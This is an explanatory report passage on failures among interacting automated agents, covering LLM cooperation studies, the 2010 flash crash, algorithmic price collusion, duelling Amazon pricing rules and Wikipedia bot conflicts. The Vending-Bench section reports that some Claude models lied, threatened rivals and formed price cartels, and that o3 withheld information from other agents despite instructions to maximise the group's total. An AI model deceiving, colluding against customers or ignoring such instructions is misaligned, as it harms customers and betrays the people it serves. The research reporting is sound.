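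In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found no relation between capability and cooperation among eight models from several developers. Ten copies of a model had to complete tasks that required information held by the others. Sending information carried no penalty, and all the agents had instructions to maximise the group's total. A simple program that immediately requested information, answered requests and submitted tasks completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

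The researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time to distinguish unwillingness from inability. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
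| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

OpenAI's o3 handled its own tasks almost perfectly when replies were guaranteed, so its low total came mainly from failing to help others. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but made mistakes in its own requests and submissions. The reason for o3-mini's collapse when requests were automatic is less clear. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in ordinary play, so the number of automatic requests may be partly responsible. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, while explicit instructions roughly doubled the output of those that struggled with the task.

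These eight models date from 2025 and are too few to rule out a moderate trend. But o3, although more capable than o3-mini, performed a third as well on a task where no interests conflicted.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that no amount of capability will be enough if developers train systems against a world that does not react. They call such training solipsistic. Once a firm deploys a system, other people, institutions and programs adapt to it, and the patterns it learned cease to hold. If θ stands for the system's settings, the effect of improving them after deployment has two parts:

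change in performance = direct gain from the new θ + effect of others' responses to it

Under their assumptions, the first part is positive and the second is negative. When others respond strongly enough, the second outweighs the first, and further training makes the deployed system perform worse even as its test scores rise.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly capable system could not reliably predict how the others will respond, because they are predicting its behaviour too. It would have to model their model of its model, and so on, and wherever it stopped, it would again be treating the others as fixed. Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of better modelling have not produced reliable long-range forecasts, because traders act on any forecast that works.

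The argument is strongest where one side's adaptation hurts the other, as the proof assumes. In a mixed-motive game, adaptation can also help the other side. When one agent on the server stopped fighting, the others' responses made it better off. To reach a truce, an agent only had to realise that the others might have different instructions and then ask them, without working through an endless chain of predictions.

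Trivedi and colleagues also argue that if scale were enough, failures among interacting agents should diminish as capability grows, and they say this has not happened. The truces in Anthropic's experiments are a counterexample, since failures did diminish there. But the results cannot show that capability was the cause, because successive models also differ in how their developer trained them to behave.

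Experiments with simulated businesses suggest that such training matters a great deal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and made less money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model tested, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents and, even allowing for that, proposed coordination more than twice as often.

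Anderson traces part of this pattern to Anthropic's decision to train some Claude models to resist exploitation by hostile agents. In the vending contest, those models lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. Anthropic then left that training out of Opus 4.8, and according to Anderson the behaviour disappeared, although Andon Labs still counted the four cartels. Firms whose agents deal with rivals have good reason to want the training back. The truces came from copies of one model, whose developer gained nothing if one copy beat another. Agents that competing firms have each trained not to give way may be slower to apologise.

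## Records from markets run by trading and pricing algorithms

Most of the fights and cartels among language-model agents took place in simulations. In financial markets, programs with rival owners have traded against each other with real money for decades, and the exchanges keep detailed records. The best-known failure is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen, and no news explained either movement.

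### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. They published their findings in September 2010, and the CFTC still hosts them under the title *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Their account centres on the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index and which trades only on one electronic platform in Chicago. In Eastern time, events ran as follows:

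1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price and however quickly that used up the order.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which carried the pressure into the stock market.
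3. Between 2:41 and 2:44, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings.
4. With few other buyers left, their programs began passing contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.
5. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds.
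6. Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and then recovered.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

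High volume usually means that many people want to trade, so a program that sells in proportion to volume will normally speed up when buyers are plentiful. That no longer holds when intermediaries pass the same contracts around. Suppose other investors trade B contracts a minute, and intermediaries resell each contract from the selling program k times. If V is the volume in one minute, the volume in the next is

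V' = B + 0.09(1 + k)V

Without reselling, volume settles at about 1.10B and the program sells 0.10B a minute. With five resales, volume settles at about 2.17B and the program sells 0.20B a minute, twice as fast, although no new buyers have arrived. With eleven or more, 0.09(1 + k) exceeds 1 and volume grows without limit. The official account gives no figure for k, so the calculation shows how such a loop could work, not how strong it was. This sale took about twenty minutes, whereas the regulators noted that an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

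### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*, used confidential records that identify the account on each side of every E-mini trade. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading on the three days before 6 May, and classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounted for about 34 per cent of volume on those days and 29 per cent on 6 May. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, compared with the 75,000 on sale.

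The researchers then compared, second by second, how the traders' holdings moved with prices. While prices fell, this relationship changed for slower intermediaries but hardly changed for high-frequency traders. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues had concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. In the published version, the researchers draw no conclusion about causes from these comparisons, because prices and holdings influence each other. They do report that high-frequency traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell further.

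Mutual misadjustment can occur even when every program behaves as usual, so unchanged behaviour does not rule it out. A program that quickly resells the contracts it buys works well when an investor soon arrives to buy them. While prices fell on 6 May, long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought, so these programs were selling to other programs that also resold quickly.

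Five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulation that contributed to the conditions behind it. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel to mislead others about supply or demand. According to Fortune (2016), regulators said his program had placed about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, and changed them thousands of times before cancelling them. The CFTC's order (2016) records his admission that he manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no more prison time because he had helped them identify other cheats, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

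Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's manipulation of the market that day caused the crash. They examined the E-mini's order book to the millisecond and found the surplus of sell orders that his conduct would produce, but only at prices well away from the current one. Surpluses that far away had almost no relation to later price changes. The researchers could not rule out that some programs watched those distant orders and withdrew because of them. That would have been successful deception, which the first section distinguishes from misadjustment.

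CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, rejected the emphasis on the mutual fund company. It said the sale was ordinary hedging and its own markets had worked properly. By its figures, reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the order made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it ran. CME had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The second percentage is also weak evidence, because the program was set to sell a small share of volume however much the volume grew. If passing contracts around inflated the total volume, the order would look smaller than it was.

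The market data company Nanex argued that the fund's program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and never sold at the price buyers were already offering. An order that waits for a buyer cannot use up the remaining bids. Kirilenko and colleagues countered by citing Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the fund's own trading records and found that about half of the orders were market orders, which sell immediately at whatever price is available.

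In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep prices aligned by buying an asset where it is cheap and selling the equivalent where it is expensive. INSEAD Knowledge, describing this research, reports that prices had diverged across trading venues just before the crash, and that the stocks affected first were the first to fall. A seller in one market then had to rely on the buyers in that market alone, which made the sale very costly.

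Large sales have also preceded crashes in which high-frequency programs played no known part. Kyle and Obizhaeva list several such sales, including Société Générale's sale of stock index futures in January 2008, when the French bank was unwinding a rogue trader's positions. These cases weaken the claim that a large order causes a crash only when fast programs are involved, but they leave open whether such programs can make a crash faster or deeper.

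The timing is also evidence against blaming the order alone. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising. The difference was that other traders had become more willing to buy. Heavy automated traffic is not enough to cause a crash either. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, which had the most messages of any day on the exchange until then. Conditions were similarly tense, and prices followed a similar path over the same hour but did not crash.

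The records support much of the explanation that the crash arose from interactions among market participants. They show that programs passed contracts among themselves, buyers withdrew, and arbitrage carried the selling from futures into shares. The records don't establish how much the loop between volume and selling contributed, or that a different selling program or slower traders would have prevented the crash. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in a statement called *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

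Two gaps in the evidence will probably never be filled. Nobody can rerun the afternoon with one trader removed, and, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, analysts have no access to the trading programs. A record of trades shows what each program did at the prices that occurred, but not what it would have done at other prices.

Losses are also hard to count, because when someone sells at far too low a price, the buyer gains what the seller loses. The fund company lost heavily on its sale, but those who bought near the bottom made large gains unless an exchange cancelled the trade. The crash counts as mutual misadjustment only for traders who all ended up worse off, and the published records don't identify them. The clearest joint loss came from trades that willing buyers and sellers missed because their programs had stopped dealing.

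### Spikes that last a second

Smaller events of the same kind are common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for sudden jumps, in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 jumps, more than ten per trading day across the market. Because people can hardly react in that time, the researchers inferred that the jumps came from machines acting on machines.

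The speed of the price moves shows that machines were trading, but not that several of them misjudged one another. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, attributed most of the short crashes they studied to a type of order that lets one trader sweep through the offers on a single exchange without waiting for better prices elsewhere. A single order of this type can produce the same price pattern as a chain reaction among algorithms. The share of the 18,520 very fast price moves that involved misadjustment is therefore unknown.

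Larger events have followed in other markets. Prices of US government bonds jumped and fell back within minutes on 15 October 2014, and sterling lost about 9 per cent against the dollar in early Asian trading on 7 October 2016 before recovering much of the loss.

In the most recent case, Ashishkumar Chauhan, head of India's National Stock Exchange, blamed trading algorithms for disorder in the auction that sets closing prices (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). He told traders to retrain their programs instead of asking the regulator to change the auction. If he is right, the programs were badly fitted to the auction's rules. But his claim is not the finding of an investigation, and an exchange has reasons to defend its own design.

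British regulators have also found faults, though these were inside single firms. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that in November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority told banks to strengthen their controls on algorithmic trading after finding failures that had left them with unintended positions.

*Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when AI agents at different institutions respond to similar information. The committee warned that the agents could amplify volatility and shortages of liquidity, which is the ease with which traders can buy or sell without moving the price. Deputy governor Sarah Breeden had made a similar point in June, saying that the danger arises if agents react in unison, as quoted in *Bank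 of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026). These warnings concern future risks, and the Bank has not attributed any past crash to such agents.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Programs that adapt to each other can also become stable, at their customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated sellers that set prices by Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for each price p in each situation s. After charging p, earning profit π and arriving in a new situation s', it updates the entry:

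new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in s']

Here α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ sets how much future profit counts compared with current profit. The seller usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time goes on.

In the basic version, two sellers with constant costs chose among 15 prices. Customers bought more from the cheaper seller, but the other still made some sales. Each seller saw only the prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. The sellers could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate. A run ended when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

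Calvano and colleagues measured the profits of competing pricing algorithms on a scale from 0, the level with ordinary competition, to 1, the level a monopolist would earn. Pairs of algorithms ended at about 0.7 to 0.9 across a wide range of settings. With four sellers, the average was still above 0.5. The result also held when sellers had different costs or demand was uncertain.

High prices alone could mean that the sellers had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut prices too, and both sellers then raised them gradually over the next several rounds. The price war made the original cut unprofitable, which showed that the sellers had learned to keep prices high by punishing cuts.

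The pairs settled even though each seller's rival kept changing, partly because the method has both sellers experiment less over time, so each faces a steadier opponent. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more, which would take decades for a shop that changed its prices every hour.

A shop could train its pricing program in a simulator first, but the program would then meet rivals it had not trained with. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) paired sellers that had learned to collude in separate training runs. The collusion consistently broke down and the sellers competed. Their threats and reconciliations were a convention shared only with their training partners. This is mutual misadjustment for the sellers, though their customers benefit. Collusion survived the change of partner when the researchers restricted the strategies that sellers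 could learn.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied margins there after pricing software became widely available around 2017. No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing, such as how often it changed its prices. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose by 28 per cent if both adopted the software, compared with areas where neither did. Margins did not rise if only one adopted it.

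That contrast makes better demand forecasts an unlikely explanation for the increase, since they would have helped a lone adopter too. Margins also took about a year to start rising after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. However, the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted it, and they could not inspect the software or check, as Calvano and colleagues did, whether a price cut set off a price war.

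Programs can also keep prices high without having learned to respond to one another if competitors use the same supplier, because the coordination may then come from the shared software and data. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) cites the software company RealPage, whose product many US landlords use to set rents. One estimate puts the added cost to tenants at $3.8 billion a year, and the company has faced a lawsuit over it.

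### What decides between instability and collusion

Part of the answer is whether a seller that breaks ranks can expect to suffer for it. Let C be a seller's profit per round while all keep prices high, D its profit in a round in which it alone undercuts, and N its profit in the price war that follows. If the war never ends, undercutting does not pay as long as

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

In the earlier example of four sellers who share 100 customers, C was 125, D was 499 and N was 0, so δ must be at least 0.75. With two sellers, C is 250 and a δ of 0.5 is enough. If the rival takes two rounds to notice a price cut, the undercutter collects D twice, which raises the δ that the two sellers need to about 0.71.

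Two petrol stations on the same road are well placed to collude, since each can see the other's prices, knows whose they are, and will face the same competitor next year. Collusion is harder for E-mini traders because the exchange hides their identities, more than 15,000 accounts took part, and traders cannot single out and punish someone who dumps contracts on them. In a crash, each holder of unwanted contracts also wants to sell first, so there is no high price that the traders can all defend.

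The formula gives the conditions under which collusion can last, but it doesn't show that learning algorithms will collude, since competing hard is also an equilibrium. In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero simulated two Q-learning sellers that set prices in turn, and found that the outcome depends on how uncertain the market is. With moderate uncertainty, the sellers either settled on one price or repeatedly undercut each other step by step until one jumped back up. With more uncertainty, only price wars occurred, probably because a seller that loses customers can't easily tell whether a rival has cut its price or demand has fallen. Profits still stayed above the competitive level.

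An algorithm's ability to adapt can matter more than the number of sellers. The two formulas that ran up the price of a biology book on Amazon each responded to a single rival whose price was visible, but neither could adjust based on the result, which was useless to both sellers.

Clearer price signals and more predictable demand help trading programs avoid misreading each other, but they also help sellers detect undercutting. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has warned both that AI trading agents might amplify volatility and that they might collude, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

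### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move too far or too fast. Stop Logic, the one that stopped the E-mini, is meant for cascades of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each such sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Stop Logic halts trading when a cascade would carry the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini. The halt lasts 5 to 20 seconds, depending on the contract, and traders can still place, change and cancel orders during it. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction that finds a single opening price from all the waiting orders.

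The five-second pause probably helped by letting buy orders collect. In continuous trading, a sell order takes the best bid available at that moment, even if a better one would arrive a second later. An auction can match the sell order with the later bid. The pause did little to slow the mutual fund company's program directly, because the program measured volume over a full minute, and the pause removed only about a twelfth of that.

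CME Group reported that the E-mini reopened three ticks (0.75 index points) higher and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes. This is a single case, and the labelling of late prices changed at nearly the same time. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label those prices as late, and the recovery began at once. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers regard this explanation as tentative, and the pause may have allowed the labelling to catch up.

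Circuit breakers can also do harm, because traders know how large a fall will trigger them. In January 2016 China introduced one that suspended share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator withdrew it. The regulator said investors had rushed to sell before trading was halted.

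A halt also requires an authority that can stop all the competing systems. CME could halt the E-mini because all E-mini trading happens on its platform, but it had no power over the exchanges where shares traded. More than three minutes after E-mini trading resumed, Accenture shares fell to one cent. No comparable authority can pause pricing at two competing petrol stations or online shops, and a short pause would not help against collusion because the programs would resume with the same policies.

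According to the Hong Kong news site Now Finance (2026), the Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to study whether AI agents herd, and whether regulators need circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. An agent that trades on exchanges in several countries can move its orders to any that remain open, so a kill switch would have to work on all of them at once.

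## Fixed-rule systems and the failures that need no learning

The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts on the day of the flash crash followed a written rule and had no ability to learn, so it kept applying the rule after it no longer suited the market. Rivals run a lot of fixed-rule software against each other.

Earlier sections dealt mostly with learning agents. Some of the findings depend on a policy that changes during play, so they cannot apply to fixed rules. Others concern agents that had stopped learning before they met, such as the laser tag players whose scores collapsed when they played with agents they had not trained with. A policy that no longer changes is a fixed rule to its opponent, whether a person wrote it or training produced it. Similar failures should therefore occur between programs that never learned, and several well-documented cases show that they do.

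### Two booksellers

In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. Eisen tracked the prices of the new copies and worked out the rules that their sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen, 2011). Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

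If bordeebook charges B at the start of a round, then by the end of it

profnath's price = 0.9983 × B
bordeebook's new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B ≈ 1.2684 × B

The price therefore rose by about 27 per cent a round and doubled in just under three days. Eisen did not see where the climb began, but from $100 the number of rounds n needed to reach the peak of $23,698,655.93 is

n = ln(236,987) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 12.376 / 0.2378 ≈ 52

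or about seven and a half weeks. The recorded prices fit the formula closely. When profnath's copy cost $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's rule put the other at about $2.2 million, and ten more rounds from there come within $50 of the peak.

Each rule makes sense against a rival whose price stays fixed. If the other copy stays at $100, profnath charges $99.83 and has the cheapest new copy on the page. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so it could list a copy at a higher price, hope that a cautious buyer would pay extra, and then buy profnath's copy to fill the order. That plan needs a margin, and 27 per cent on a $100 book is reasonable. Neither owner seems to have considered that the other price might also come from a formula.

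On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had corrected the price, but that alone would not have broken the loop. If both rules had stayed in force, the book would have returned to its peak price after about 51 more rounds.

Engineers use the term "loop gain" for the factor by which a change is multiplied when it passes through both systems and returns to where it started. If one seller charges *a* times the other's price and the other charges *b* times the first's, the loop gain is *ab*. Prices rise without limit when the loop gain is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would have a loop gain of 0.9966, and their prices would halve about every 204 rounds.

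Rules that add or subtract a fixed amount behave differently. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could use outside software to keep a price, for example, always $1 below a rival's. Two such rules have a gain of exactly 1, and the price falls by $2 a round until it reaches a set floor. Prices settle at a sensible level if each rule also depends on something outside the loop. For example, if each seller charges half the rival's price plus $20, the gain is a quarter and prices approach $40 from any starting point. Eisen noted that the two sellers' software had no sanity check, and even a simple upper limit would have stopped the climb, although both copies would have stayed priced at that limit.

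The same condition applied to the flash crash model in the previous section, where volume grew without limit once 0.09(1 + k) exceeded 1. It also explains why gradient learners spiral away from equilibrium in the xy game, since every step multiplies their squared distance by 1 + η². In all three cases, two responses amplify each other, though each is harmless alone.

The spiral cost the booksellers little. While it lasted, neither had any real chance of selling a new copy, and buyers could choose a used one instead. Eisen thought it impossible that he had found the only example. That is plausible because the two rules were so simple, but we can't tell from a single listing how often such spirals occur.

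### One mistake between two retaliators

The price spiral could start without a mistake, but in other pairs of fixed rules, a rare mistake does lasting damage because each program retaliates against the other's retaliation. The standard example is Tit for Tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are again 3 each if both players cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and for years many researchers took it as a model of how to deal firmly but fairly with a rival.

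Two copies of Tit for Tat that never make a mistake earn 3 a round indefinitely. Now let each player's move come out wrong with a small probability e. If A defects by mistake, B copies the defection in the next round, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In the round after that they swap. They go on defecting in turn, each earning 5 and 0 alternately, until another mistake occurs. The pair can be in any of three patterns:

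| Pattern | Average payoff each | Effect of one more mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | Defection in turn |
| Defection in turn | 2.5 | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection, equally often |
| Mutual defection | 1 | Defection in turn |

While the players take turns defecting, one is due to defect and the other to cooperate in each round. If the one due to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate and continue to do so. If the one due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect and keep defecting, because each copies the other's last move.

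Let m, a and d be the long-run shares of time in mutual cooperation, alternation and mutual defection. A mistake by either player ends mutual cooperation, so the pair leaves it at rate 2e. It returns from alternation at rate e, because only one player's mistake has that effect. Mutual defection works the same way. In the long run, departures and arrivals balance:

2e × m = e × a
2e × d = e × a
m + a + d = 1

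The error rate cancels, which leaves m = 1/4, a = 1/2 and d = 1/4. The average payoff is

(1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25

Two Tit for Tat players that occasionally make errors earn the same long-run average as two players who toss a coin for every move. This holds whether or not the calculation includes rounds in which both players err. Cutting the error rate from one move in a hundred to one in a million does not raise the average. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that Tit for Tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

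A lower error rate delays the damage. With one wrong move in a hundred, the players' expected payoff is still about 2.58 in the 50th round and 2.38 in the 100th. With one in a thousand, the decline takes ten times as long. Systems will mostly avoid the damage if they interact only briefly, but not if they deal with each other every day for years.

The fix is to forgive some defections at random. After the other player defects, each player cooperates with probability g and otherwise retaliates as before. A quarrel then ends after about 1/g rounds, however rare mistakes are. The next table assumes that one move in a hundred goes wrong. Its last column ignores mistakes and gives the two-round total for a player who deliberately defects once and then cooperates. A player who cooperates in both rounds earns 6.

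| Chance of forgiving a defection (g) | Long-run average payoff | Two-round total from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 5.00 |
| 1% | 2.55 | 5.03 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 5.30 |
| One third | 2.97 | 6.00 |

Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the loss. If g is the probability of forgiveness, a player who cheats earns 5 in the first round and an average of 3g in the second. This is less than the 6 earned by cooperating in both rounds as long as g is below one third. Molander reached the same general conclusion, that some unconditional generosity repairs Tit for Tat without exposing the player to exploitation. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) proves for a wider class of strategies that when both players are generous in this sense, mutual cooperation is the only pattern play can settle into.

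A generous rule has to suit the order of play as well as the opponent. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. When two copies move at the same time, a single mistake leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both return to cooperation. When the players move in turn, the rule can no longer recover this way. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* gives scores for games of 100 rounds with 5 per cent errors, in which two unconditional cooperators would score 190 each. Two copies of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift scored 106.5 each, and two copies of Tit for Tat scored 104.5 each. When the two rules played each other, Tit for Tat scored 176.7 and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift 162.3, because as a pair they correct errors. Testing each program only against a copy of itself would not have shown that the two rules do far better together.

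Hand-written rules can handle noise at least as well as trained ones. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports tournaments in which each move had a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. DBS, a hand-written strategy designed to allow for noise, averaged 2.573 points a turn, while the best trained strategy averaged 2.534. DBS took about six times as long to run as one of its trained competitors, which would matter in a market but probably not in a negotiation.

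### Bots that undo each other's edits

Wikipedia's public edit history records how bots with fixed rules interact over many years. Volunteers run these programs to make routine edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) examined 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted reverts, which are edits that undo someone's work by restoring an earlier version of a page. On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human editor reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Successive reverts were about a month apart, and some exchanges lasted for years.

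Most of these reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggested that the editions had slightly different naming rules and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. If so, bots that were all built to help undid each other's work because they followed different conventions. The researchers believed this conflict ended in 2013, when Wikipedia moved the links to a shared database, Wikidata.

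Bots reverted each other often mainly because they edited so much. On English Wikipedia, about 0.2 per cent of bots' edits reverted other bots, while 7.9 per cent of people's edits reverted other people.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, also examined what the reverts were for. A typical case began when a person renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States to change the dash in its title. Older titles that used to forward readers to the article now forwarded them twice, so a bot named Xqbot corrected one of them. Seven months later, another person changed the dash back. A second bot, DarknessBot, then corrected the same page, which restored its earlier text and therefore counted as a revert of Xqbot. Both bots ran the same code and did what their owners wanted, so any disagreement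 was between the people who renamed the article.

Geiger and Halfaker found that work on forwarding pages and language links accounted for 95.8 per cent of bot reverts in Wikipedia articles across seven languages. Of 561,936 reverts, 93.9 per cent drew no revert in return on the same article. Tsvetkova and colleagues had found that 46 per cent of bot pairs with any reverts between them on English Wikipedia had reverted in both directions, but that figure counts pairs of bots, not reverts returned on the same article. Two bots that each tidy thousands of pages will eventually undo each other's work on different pages and for unrelated reasons.

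Geiger and Halfaker calculated that real conflict accounted for at most 4 per cent of bot reverts, with a best estimate of about 0.5 per cent. The lower figure counts only repeated reverts within 180 days that matched no known kind of maintenance, so it could miss slower disputes. Both researchers had long contributed to Wikipedia, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, which gave them a stake in its reputation. They also knew how to read its logs, and they published their data and code.

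The conflicts they did confirm had several causes:

- Mathbot compiled lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form. FrescoBot shortened such links wherever it found them. They undid each other's work 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012, until somebody noticed and Mathbot's owner changed the code.
- After a vote to rename a category of video games, an administrator gave Cydebot the new name but forgot to update the page that RussBot relied on. Each bot then moved the articles back to the name it had.
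- In July 2016 a bug in CyberBot II made it damage references that it should have repaired. AnomieBOT restored them, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages.

Mathbot and FrescoBot fit the definition of mutual misadjustment well, since each program worked as intended but together they wasted both owners' effort. RussBot and Cydebot also worked as written, and an owner who inspected one bot's code would have found nothing to fix. CyberBot II, however, malfunctioned and would have damaged the references even with no other bot present; the other bot only turned the fault into a repeating exchange.

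Wikipedia is a mild test because its bot owners mostly want the same encyclopedia. They need approval for each task and must answer complaints, and any administrator can block a bot. Mathbot also caused one dispute in which the owners disagreed, over whether its lists should link to certain kinds of page. Dozens of people argued for two months, writing 17,500 words, before they agreed that Mathbot would keep separate lists outside the encyclopedia proper. Commercial rivals have no discussion page for settling such disputes. A low rate of conflict on Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence about markets, but the study gives good reason to distrust any count of machine conflicts based only on logs.

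### Routing policies with no resting point

Network operators are closer to real rivals. The internet consists of thousands of separately owned networks. *Interdomain Routing* (Feamster, 2007) describes them as having independent economic and performance objectives but needing to cooperate so that everyone can reach everyone else. Through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), each network tells its neighbours which path it currently uses to a destination. Each then chooses among the paths its neighbours offer by its own ranking, which may reflect costs and contracts instead of distance.

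Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, asked whether such choices must eventually stop changing. They call an assignment of paths stable if every network has its highest-ranked path among those its neighbours offer, a condition close to a Nash equilibrium. They proved that some sets of rankings have no stable assignment.

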